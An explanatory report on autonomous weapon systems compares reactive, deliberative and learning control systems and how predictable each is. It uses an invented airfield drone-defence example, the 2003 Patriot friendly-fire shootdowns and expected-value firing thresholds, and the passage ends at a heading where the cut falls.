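# Reactive, deliberative and learning weapon systems: how each decides and how far it can be predicted

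## What the three types are and what predictability means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone launches it or switches it on, uses its sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, entered service in 1980. During an engagement, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

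Sari points out that there is no authoritative account of what "selecting" a target means. The usual assumption is that an operator gives the machine a target profile, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the machine searches its area for individual objects that fit, rather than drawing up its own list of things to attack.

Most official definitions follow this pattern. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that oversees the laws of war, both use definitions close to the sentence that opens this section. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Under the draft characterization in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) ("LAWS" stands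 for lethal autonomous weapon systems), a weapon still qualifies when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. The ICRC (2026) called a later version workable and urged states to keep it. The wording changed again, however, and in a UN transcript of the drafting, Israel's delegate welcomes the added words "with lethal force". In another UN transcript, the group's chair says it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the treaty's members gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

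None of this wording depends on how the machine turns sensor data into a decision to fire, so a landmine and a drone with an onboard neural network can both meet it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticizes existing treaties and principles for not distinguishing conventional autonomous weapons from those that run on modern AI. Sorting weapons by how they decide is one way to make that distinction.

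### The sense-decide-act loop

Every physical autonomous system repeats a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The breakdown below comes from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Sensors such as a radar, a camera or a pressure plate collect raw data. Sensing software then interprets the data, often by comparing it with patterns in the computer's memory. For example, it can turn radar returns into a single object with a speed and heading. The control system uses the processed data to choose an action. Actuators, such as motors and hydraulics, supply the force, and end-effectors, such as wheels, wings or a gun, apply it to the world. The action changes the surroundings, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle starts again. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence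 and robotics* (2019) describes the same closed loop as "sense-think-act". The parts can be in separate machines, as when a network links a radar in one place to a launcher in another.

An error early in the loop carries through to the later steps. If the sensing software mistakes an airliner for a missile, even a faultless control system will respond as if the airliner were a missile.

### Three ways of deciding

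A *reactive system* follows fixed rules that map a sensed situation directly to an action. The simplest example is a landmine, which has a single rule to detonate if the weight on its plate is between two set values.

A *deliberative system* predicts the outcome of each action it could take, scores how good each outcome is using a formula called a value function, and picks the action whose outcome scores highest. To make these predictions, it needs a world model, a stored representation of its surroundings, how they change, and how its own actions affect them.

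A *learning system* gets some of its behaviour from data instead of having all of it specified by a programmer. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model step by step to improve its performance on examples or in trial runs. The developer then either freezes the model or lets it keep changing in service.

Other ways of classifying these weapons are more widely used. One is by the operator's role. A human "in the loop" has to give some input before the machine can finish its task, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. These categories don't depend on the type of software, and an operator can supervise a system of any of the three types. Another classification runs from "automatic" through "automated" to "autonomous" as the machine copes with more variation in its surroundings. Britain's 2017 definition was of this kind and reserved "autonomous"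 for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction, which no landmine can do. Boulanin and Verbruggen found the steps on this scale hard to measure in practice, and the ICRC sees no clear technical line between automated and autonomous. It is easier to determine whether a control system looks up a rule or compares predicted outcomes, at least for someone with access to the code.

### Where the classification comes from

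The list derives from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an "agent" as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, whether human, robot or software, and describes five kinds. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer that SIPRI wrote for diplomats, applied this scheme to weapons. It put four of the five kinds into two groups, and the larger study a year later kept the groups but renamed them.

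| Russell and Norvig's agent | How it gets to an action | Boulanin | Boulanin and Verbruggen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies if-then rules to the current sensor input | Reflex-based | Reactive |
| Model-based reflex | Applies fixed rules to the input plus a stored model of the world | Reflex-based | Reactive |
| Goal-based | Looks for actions that lead to a goal | Optimization-based | Deliberative |
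| Utility-based | Scores how good the outcomes are and looks for the best | Optimization-based | Deliberative |
| Learning | Improves with experience | Set aside in a footnote | No group; machine learning appears as a way of building software |

As the second row shows, a system counts as deliberative when it weighs the consequences of one action against those of another. Having a world model is not enough. SIPRI gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a stored map of the floor. The map helps it keep track of places its sensors cannot currently see, but fixed rules still determine what it does in each situation. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that other typologies would also work, including one that distinguishes planning based on stored cases from planning by search.

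Boulanin wrote in a footnote that the learning agent could be a further subtype, but he discussed it in his pages on machine learning. His diagram of an autonomous system still included a box marked "Learning". The 2017 study has two diagrams, one for each group, and neither has this box. It discusses learning where it compares two methods of producing software. In what the study calls handcraft programming, people define both the problem and the way to solve it. In machine learning, they build a system that can learn and then train it on large amounts of data.

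"Reactive" and "deliberative" describe what a control system does with its input, while "learning" describes where its behaviour came from, and some critics doubt that the two kinds of label belong in one list. The ICRC's 2019 report also covers all three types, under other names. It begins with rule-based algorithms whose functioning the designer fixes in advance, such as those in many air defence systems. It then covers algorithms that receive a general goal and work out how to reach it, like a robot that is given a destination and finds its own route. It ends with machine learning systems, which build their own model from sample data. The ICRC used this order because it wanted to know how far a user can foresee what each kind of software will do.

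### Two kinds of predictability, and reliability

"Predictable" has at least two senses, which the ICRC separates. Narrow predictability is knowing how the system will respond to a given input. Broad predictability is knowing what will result from activating the system in given circumstances, including what it hits, when and where. Reliability is a separate property, and means how consistently a system works as intended without failing.

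The ICRC uses the anti-personnel mine as an illustration. A mine can be highly reliable, in that it goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it. It can also be highly predictable in the narrow sense, since anyone who knows the trigger weight knows what the mine will do under a given load. Yet the soldier who buries it does not know who or what will step on it, or in which year. In most conflicts where armies laid such mines, the effects were indiscriminate, and a treaty banned them in 1997. Much the same is true of the anti-radar loitering weapon, a far more complex device. It is a cross between a missile and a drone that waits over an area until it detects a particular radar signal, then dives on the source. The user knows which signal will set it off, but not which radar will send that signal, where the radar will be, or whether civilians will be next to it.

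Reliability can vary independently of the other two. A weapon that never malfunctions can still produce results that nobody could have forecast, and a weapon can keep breaking down even when everyone understands how it works and what it is likely to do.

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an earlier text from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives a different account of why the question arose. It says traditional engineering standards of reliability were enough until computers and robots became increasingly autonomous and began to learn. That explanation fits narrow predictability well but not broad predictability, which a mine with no computer already lacked. The text is more convincing in saying that predictability comes in degrees and that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable.

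The ICRC words the narrow sense slightly differently from the definition above, as knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. For a written rule the two definitions are equivalent, because anyone who can read the rule knows both the response and the reason for it. For a trained model they can differ. A frozen model will ordinarily give the same output each time it receives the same input, but its developers may still be unable to explain that output or predict what a new input will produce. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, therefore treats "predictable" and "understandable" as separate requirements. Chance can also weaken narrow predictability. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that reactive and deliberative systems can both use algorithms that pick at random among options, so the same input may lead to different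 behaviour on different occasions. For that reason, designers of safety-critical systems, including weapons, rarely use such algorithms.

### Why the surroundings and the task matter

According to the ICRC, a weapon's predictability and reliability depend on its design, its environment, how it interacts with that environment and how complex its task is. A weapon that behaves predictably in one place may therefore stop doing so when someone moves it or its surroundings change, even if its code stays the same.

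Engineers can model most of what an aircraft autopilot will meet, because the air holds few obstacles and its physics is well understood. They can't do the same for a self-driving car, because nobody can model with confidence what people on a city street will do next. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, surroundings are hard to model when sensors detect only part of them, when they are cluttered or unstructured, when they change, or when the same action does not always have the same effect in them. In war, there is also an opponent who studies the weapon and tries to fool it.

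The same authors also compare tasks by how precisely they can be stated, whether the result can be put into numbers, how many successive choices they take, how many options each choice has, and whether other agents are involved. A weapon that chooses among targets, routes and moments of attack can behave unexpectedly in many more ways than one that can only fire or hold fire, even if its software is fully deterministic.

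The type of control system mainly affects narrow predictability, because it determines whether a person can read the weapon's response from a rule, calculate it from a model of the world, or must find it out by trial. Broad predictability depends on both the control system and the surroundings. In the ICRC's view, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because the environment triggers the attack at a time and place the user does not know, and complex software, especially machine learning, adds narrow unpredictability. An operator can regain some broad predictability without changing the software by restricting the weapon's task, the area it operates in and how long it stays active.

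Commanders need such forecasts to follow rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Lawyers need them for Article 36 reviews, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires to determine whether a new weapon's use would be lawful. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) records early doubts about how to test weapons with learning algorithms for these reviews.

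### One airfield, three control systems

An invented example lets us compare the three types on equal terms. A ground system defends a military airfield against drones. It stands beside the runway and has a radar, a camera and a gun. Once an operator activates it, it fires without further human approval. Friendly aircraft take off and land nearby, birds cross the field, and a public road runs just outside the fence, within reach of stray rounds and falling wreckage. The attacker knows the system is there and can change how the drones fly.

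Three teams build it with identical hardware and different software.

The reactive team writes firing conditions. Its gun fires at any object that is moving within a set speed range and heading for the airfield, which is close to how the ICRC describes existing air defence systems. The deliberative team writes a world model and a value function. For each object on the radar, its software predicts the results of firing now, waiting and not firing at all, including where the wreckage would land, and chooses the option with the best score. The learning team collects radar tracks and camera images of drones, birds and aircraft and trains a model to tell them apart. The team freezes the model before delivery, and the gun fires at whatever the model classifies as a hostile drone.

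Suppose a light aircraft with a failing engine turns towards the runway, low and slow. The reactive team can predict what its version will do by checking the aircraft's speed and path against the written conditions. The deliberative team can also work out the answer, but it has to run the predictions and add up the scores. The learning team has to run its model on the track and the images to find out. None of the teams can tell from its software whether such an aircraft will appear tonight while the gun is switched on, or who will be driving along the road at that moment.

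## Reactive systems: fixed rules from sensor to action

The reactive team's whole firing rule at the airfield is to fire if an object is closing on the runway, flies faster than 50 metres per second and is inside the defended zone. Programmers call this a condition-action rule, or an if-then rule. The control system tests each new radar reading against the three conditions and keeps no record of earlier readings, which makes it a simple reflex agent in Russell and Norvig's scheme.

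Suppose the zone reaches 2 kilometres from the runway and three objects enter it on the same evening.

| Object | Closing? | Speed | In the zone? | What the gun does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking drone | Yes | 70 m/s | Yes | Fires |
| Friendly transport aircraft, landing | Yes | 72 m/s | Yes | Fires |
| Slow attacking drone | Yes | 30 m/s | Yes | Holds fire |

The gun responds correctly to the fast drone and wrongly to the other two objects, even though the radar measured accurately and the software ran the rule as written. The team wanted to shoot at attackers, but no sensor measures hostility, so the rule uses speed and heading as stand-ins. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that simple reflex systems succeed only where sensors can observe the surroundings fully, and the radar cannot observe whose side an aircraft is on.

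No minimum speed sorts the transport and both drones correctly. A minimum of 25 m/s would catch the slow drone but expose more light aircraft to fire, and a minimum of 80 m/s would spare the transport but let both drones through. A maximum of 71 m/s would spare this transport, but not another one landing at 68 m/s.

Still, the team could have filled in the whole table before anyone built the gun. This is the best case of narrow predictability, in which the team can predict even the gun's mistakes.

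### Adding memory and a map

Model-based reflex control adds a stored picture of the surroundings. In each cycle, the software updates the picture using the previous one, the new sensor reading and the system's latest action. Then it applies a fixed rule to the updated picture.

When a drone passes behind a hangar at the airfield, the simple version has no object to test until the radar detects the drone again, whereas the model-based version carries the track forward at the drone's last known speed and heading. To protect the friendly transport, the team can also store a map of the approach corridor and a list of expected landings, and add an exception that prevents firing at an object in the corridor when a landing is due.

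An attacker who learns of the exception can send a drone down the corridor at landing time. The exception also doesn't cover the light aircraft with the failing engine, which is outside the corridor and not on any list. That aircraft is safe only because it is flying below the speed limit, at, say, 35 m/s. If the team lowers the limit to 25 m/s to catch slow drones, the gun will fire at it. Each change is easy to understand separately, but the pilot's safety depends on how the exception and the lower limit work together.

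Armed forces use similar exceptions. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, they generally update air defence systems during operations with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, to mark out zones where it is safe to engage. Many missile defence systems also have identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct answer identifies the aircraft as friendly. If there is no answer, the aircraft could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder.

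### The same rule, with different consequences

The ICRC gives the landmine and the anti-radar loitering weapon as two examples of a predictable response with unpredictable effects. Both are reactive systems with even shorter rules than the airfield's. The landmine uses weight as a proxy for an enemy soldier, and the loitering weapon uses a type of radar signal as a proxy for an enemy air defence site.

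*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that attack radars to show how far narrow and broad predictability can differ. The HARM is a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is a loitering weapon that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long. If both used the same seeker and targeting algorithm, as Scharre supposes, their narrow predictability would be identical.

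To use a HARM effectively, however, the operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar, and can check beforehand whether that radar is in a town. A Harpy operator knows only roughly where radars may be and has to judge the area as a whole. If the shared algorithm mistook a civilian object for an enemy radar, a HARM would endanger that object only if it was in the missile's narrow field of view during its short flight. A Harpy would be more likely to come across the object because it searches a much larger area for much longer.

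Mines can wait far longer, and armed forces have used them much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, updated in 2026.

### Air defence and active protection systems

The Phalanx gun follows a rule similar to the airfield rule. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its control system engages only objects that are getting closer, are predicted to hit the defended point, and are moving at a speed between two limits, which the operators can adjust.

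Phalanx needs a small model of how objects move to predict their paths, so it is closer to model-based control than to simple reflex control. It is still reactive because its software applies a fixed rule to the predicted path and does not weigh alternative actions.

Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Radars and fire control have improved since, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the operating principle has not changed. When several threats arrive together, automatic air defence systems rank them by preset parameters. A close-in gun generally engages the most imminent threat, while Israel's Iron Dome estimates where a rocket will land and whether intercepting it is worthwhile.

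Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles against rockets and anti-tank missiles. Sensors detect each one as it approaches, software classifies it by speed and trajectory, and a launcher fires a countermeasure at it. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the minimum distance falls to 10 metres. No person could approve a shot in that time, so the crew controls the system mainly by switching it on and off.

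The response to a missile is easy to predict, but the effect on people near the vehicle is harder to predict. Many of these systems fire explosive rounds. The US military pioneered the technology but had not formally fielded a system by 2017, partly out of concern for civilians and friendly troops. Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war.

The best-known counts of such weapons date from 2017, when Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. They also identified 17 models of active protection system: seven in use, three in development, six that no armed force had formally acquired or used, and one retired. In 2019 the ICRC, drawing on their study, counted 154 weapons with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met its definition of an autonomous weapon system,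 and another 50 used automatic target recognition to advise a human operator, who then decided whether to attack. The ICRC added that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple, rule-based software to select and attack targets.

According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But the ICRC also sees armed forces using them against more kinds of targets and in more situations, developing swarms and more offensive loitering munitions, and rapidly bringing AI into targeting. The 2019 remark about simple software may therefore apply to a shrinking share of the weapons in service.

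### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three airmen on board. The Patriot is a long-range air defence system with a radar, missile launchers and a control station. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew in the control station sees the computer's output as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

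Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The criteria included flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, among other features, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

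The battery queried the aircraft using an encrypted code. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The British board of inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had little means of checking it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

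According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so the attack was not strictly autonomous. But they had almost no information besides the computer's classification, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, which kept them from firing even though the system stayed in automatic mode. They apparently wanted a second look before each shot (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, led the Army's later work on operator vigilance.

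Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track without any further command. As the interceptor neared the target's expected position, it switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18.

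Under two simple rules, a launcher on standby does not fire, and a system in automatic mode engages a hostile missile with the first launcher available. Together, these rules meant that an order to prepare to fire had the same effect as an order to fire.

### What investigators blamed

US Central Command pointed to the Tornado's transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted the transponder fault but also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing codes and communications, and the planning of aircraft routes. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Caplin (2004), the minister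 who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation had traced the F/A-18 shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

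The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's overall performance and concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also criticized poor combat identification and the failure to combine data from the Patriot radar and other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had properly fixed it.

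The same board judged the Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two friendly aircraft bring the total to eleven engagements, and two in eleven matches the 18 per cent rate of friendly kills that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

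Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army, saying that after the 1991 Gulf War it came to trust automatic mode too readily, cut training and put less experienced crews at the controls. An Army briefing from July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), supports part of this. According to the briefing, operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had atrophied.

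Ding (2024) doubts that a better organizational culture would have prevented the accident, and traces it to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during the Patriot's development. Some of Hawley's evidence supports this view. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks this level of automation was reasonable for Safeguard, but the Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Better training might have led a crew to question the icon on 22 March, but it would not have narrowed the criteria that produced it.

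### Does predictability make rule-based weapons safe?

An advantage of written rules is that people can examine and change them. Operators can adjust Phalanx's speed limits, and the British board could name the criteria that the Tornado had met and say how they should change. Scharre argues that the behaviour of complex autonomous systems may be predictable and safe under most conditions, and that the difficulty is finding out where it stops being so.

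The Tornado case shows that a predictable system can still cause a fatal accident. The computer applied its criteria as written, and an engineer who had compared them with the flight profile of a Tornado descending without a working transponder could have predicted the result. Predictability prevents an accident only if someone makes that comparison in time and then changes the rule, the route or the orders.

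An engineer with access to the code is much better placed to predict what the system will do than a soldier who is looking at an icon and has a minute to decide. An enemy who works out the rule can also use the system's predictability against the defender, as with the slow drone at the airfield. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking.

Large sets of rules can surprise even the people who wrote them. Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so testing every case soon becomes impractical. Three conditions give eight combinations, but thirty give more than a billion. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors.

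A program can seem correct and still fail in circumstances that nobody tested. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. The designers certainly knew about the line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

An earlier Patriot failure of this sort came in 1991, when an Iraqi missile got past a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, which found a tracking error that grew the longer the system ran. The system could therefore respond differently to the same missile on the same path, depending on when the crew had last restarted the computer. Even narrow predictability had failed, because someone who knew the rules but not the running time could not have predicted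 the response.

Human supervision is the usual safeguard, but operators can make a fatal error even when the system is right. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the US warship *Vincennes* correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a diving fighter and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this to human failure and add that a system's display may be too complex to handle in an emergency. Ding again points to earlier choices that procurement officials and contractors made about the software.

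Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misjudge the same situation in exactly the same way, whereas identical weapons share every flaw in their software. If the air force installs the reactive team's gun at twenty airfields, each one will fire on a friendly transport that lands there at 72 metres per second.

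## Deliberative systems: choosing among predicted outcomes

The reactive gun fires at a friendly transport because its rule covers speed, heading and position but not the consequences of firing. The deliberative system predicts and compares those consequences, so its developers don't write a list of targets.

### World model, value function, search and choice

The *world model* supplies the predictions. At the airfield, it contains the radar tracks, the landing schedule, a map that includes the public road, and equations for how a drone flies and how wreckage falls.

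The reactive team's improved version also has a map and a landing schedule, but it only looks things up in them and applies a fixed rule. The deliberative version runs its model forward once for each possible action and compares the results.

The *value function* turns each predicted outcome into a number. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's example, a robot that has to pick up an object might score 1 for picking it up, 0 for failing, and 0.5 for picking it up but then dropping it. They call the world model, the value function and the planning rules "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", terms they borrow from the computer scientist Gerhard Weiss, but add that all three are numerical.

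*Search* is the procedure that generates possible actions and selects which ones to evaluate. One drone with two possible actions has only two options to compare. Five drones with three options each have 243 combinations, and if they choose again at each of four successive moments, there are almost 3.5 billion possible plans. Software with a few seconds to act usually can't evaluate them all, so programmers give it ways to skip most of them.

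A* (pronounced "A star") is a common method for planning routes. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the lowest-cost route without checking every alternative. Other methods stop when time runs out and use the best plan they have found. With these methods, a busy computer may choose a different plan from an idle one, even with the same sensor data.

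The last step is the *choice*. When the software isn't certain what an action will lead to, the standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and V(o) is the outcome's score. The software multiplies each score by its probability, adds the results, and repeats this for every action it is considering.

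Russell and Norvig's two kinds of deliberative agent differ in their value functions. A goal-based system checks only whether an outcome meets the goal. If the goal is to stop hostile drones from reaching the runway, shooting one down over an empty field counts the same as shooting it down over a road. A utility-based system grades the outcomes, so it can rank the field above the road. Boulanin and Verbruggen consider utility-based systems more efficient, and preferable when reaching the goal takes a series of actions. A goal-based weapon does not account for harm to bystanders unless programmers write it into the goal or add separate constraints.

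### When the airfield gun fires

Suppose the deliberative team gives destroying a hostile drone a score of +100, hitting anything else −400, and waiting +10. Assume the gun always hits what it shoots at. If *p* is the probability that the object is hostile, firing has an expected value of 100p − 400(1 − p), or 500p − 400.

The table shows the results for three values of *p* and what happens if the team cuts the penalty for a wrong hit from 400 to 300.

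| Chance that the object is hostile | Score for firing, penalty 400 | Action | Score for firing, penalty 300 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | −15 | Waits | 8 | Waits |
| 80% | 0 | Waits | 20 | Fires |
| 83% | 15 | Fires | 32 | Fires |

With the original penalty, the gun switches from waiting to firing when the chance that the object is hostile passes 82%, where 500p − 400 equals 10. With the lower penalty, it switches at 77.5%. The gun would therefore fire at an object with an 80% chance of being hostile under the lower penalty, but wait under the original one.

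This version can correctly handle the two objects that the reactive gun got wrong, the friendly transport and the slow drone. If the transport is on the landing schedule and answers the IFF query, the world model might estimate a 2% chance that it is hostile. Firing then scores −390, whatever the aircraft's speed. The slow drone has no such evidence in its favour, so the estimated chance that it is hostile may well be above 82%.

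As long as the scores stay fixed and there are only two actions, the gun behaves exactly like a reactive gun with the rule "fire if the chance is above 82%". The team could write this rule down and predict the gun's response just as easily. Deliberation becomes useful when there are too many combinations to write out, or when the scores depend on circumstances, such as how close the drone is to a parked aircraft. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its main advantage is flexibility, because the system can handle situations that its designers did not foresee. However, the designers will not have worked out in advance how the system responds to those situations.

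### Where the surprises come from

Near the switching point, a small change in the input can reverse the decision, so the gun waits at 81% but fires at 83%. To predict the gun's response, an engineer has to know the probability to within about a percentage point, which is difficult when the estimate comes from a noisy radar.

Repeated decisions make this worse, because the gun decides again each time it waits but can't undo a shot. Suppose the true estimate is just below 82%, and noise gives each reading a 5% chance of going over that threshold. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 goes over is 64%. The team can reduce the problem by requiring several high readings in a row before the gun fires.

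By the team's own scores, though, these reversals lose few points on average. At 81%, firing scores only 5 points less than waiting. The gun is hard to predict near the switching point because its choice is so sensitive there, but a large expected loss would have to come from an error elsewhere.

The world model is one place where such an error can arise. The light aircraft with the failing engine is not on the schedule, does not answer the IFF query, and is heading for the runway. If the model estimates a 90% chance that it is hostile, firing scores 50 and the gun fires. But if only 60% of objects that look like this are hostile, the system has done the arithmetic correctly with the wrong probability, and the score should have been −100.

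Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that any model simplifies the world, so there is always a risk of a "corner case", a situation that the model does not represent. Righetti (2016) makes a similar point about self-driving cars in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the record of an ICRC expert meeting. A car's software bases its decisions on a model of the world built from sensors, maps and other stored information. That makes it very hard to predict what the car will do if a sensor works badly, someone jumps around in front of it to trick it, or it meets a situation it has never been in.

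The attacker could fool this model too by sending a drone down the approach corridor at landing time. The model can also mispredict where wreckage will land after a correct shot. If the wreckage takes ten seconds to fall and the model leaves out a crosswind of 10 metres per second, the prediction could be off by as much as 100 metres, which could put the wreckage on the road instead of the grass.

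A system with accurate sensors and a perfect world model can still choose badly if its value function leaves out something that matters. The scores above cover what the gun hits but not where the wreckage lands, so even a perfect prediction that the wreckage would hit a car would not change the gun's choice. Suppose a drone over the road has a 95% chance of being hostile. Firing has an expected value of 75, so the gun fires. If there is a 25% chance that the wreckage will hit a car, and the team adds a penalty of 400 for that outcome, the expected value falls by 100 to −25 and the gun waits.

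Omissions can also make the weapon too cautious. The team gave waiting a flat score of +10, as if it could do no harm. If waiting instead scores −100 when the object is hostile, because the drone then reaches the runway, the gun should fire at any object more than about 67% likely to be hostile. With the original scores, it would let through a drone that was 75% likely to be hostile.

### Who sets the scores?

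Someone has to set the penalty of 400 by judgment rather than measurement. It treats one wrong hit as four times as bad as one correct hit is good. The legal principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Boulanin and Verbruggen call it debatable whether this principle and the principle of precaution could, or should, ever be put into terms that a computer can use.

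*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), partly funded by the US Department of Defense, examines how a computer could weight ethical attributes, assuming they can already be measured. The method is mainly meant to let automated tests run through many scenarios without stopping for human judgment on each one, while a commander still makes the final choice. But according to the paper, an autonomous system could also use the method to derive its own weights and then decide whether to fire at a target.

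The paper's invented example has two scenarios in which an armed force might use an autonomous weapon. Each has a score for force protection, which stands for military advantage, and a score for proportionality. The higher the weighted total, the more favourable it is to use the weapon there. Three ways of calculating the weights give these results:

| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 (scores 15 and 4) | Scenario 2 (scores 8 and 10) |
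|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison with an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Two methods rank the first scenario higher and one ranks the second higher. The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection drops below about 46%, which is close to the equal weighting.

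Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgment should go into the weights. However, the method that uses an expert's estimates oddly gives an attribute more weight the further the simulation's results are from those estimates. The expert put the relative variability of proportionality in the two scenarios at 10% and 90%, while the simulation gave 20% and 80%, and this gap produced the weight of 0.93. If the expert's estimates had matched the simulation, the formula would have given proportionality no weight.

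The paper's principle is that an attribute that varies little should count for less. In its example, casualties get a lower weight if they stay high in every scenario. This makes some sense for ranking options that would all kill about the same number of people, because the number does not help distinguish them. It would be a poor principle for deciding whether to fire at all, since holding fire might avoid those deaths.

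The method also gives a reviewer more to check. A reviewer can look at a penalty of 400, ask who chose it and work out the switching point. If the weapon calculates the weights from its own simulations, the reviewer would also need to know which simulations it ran.

### Random search

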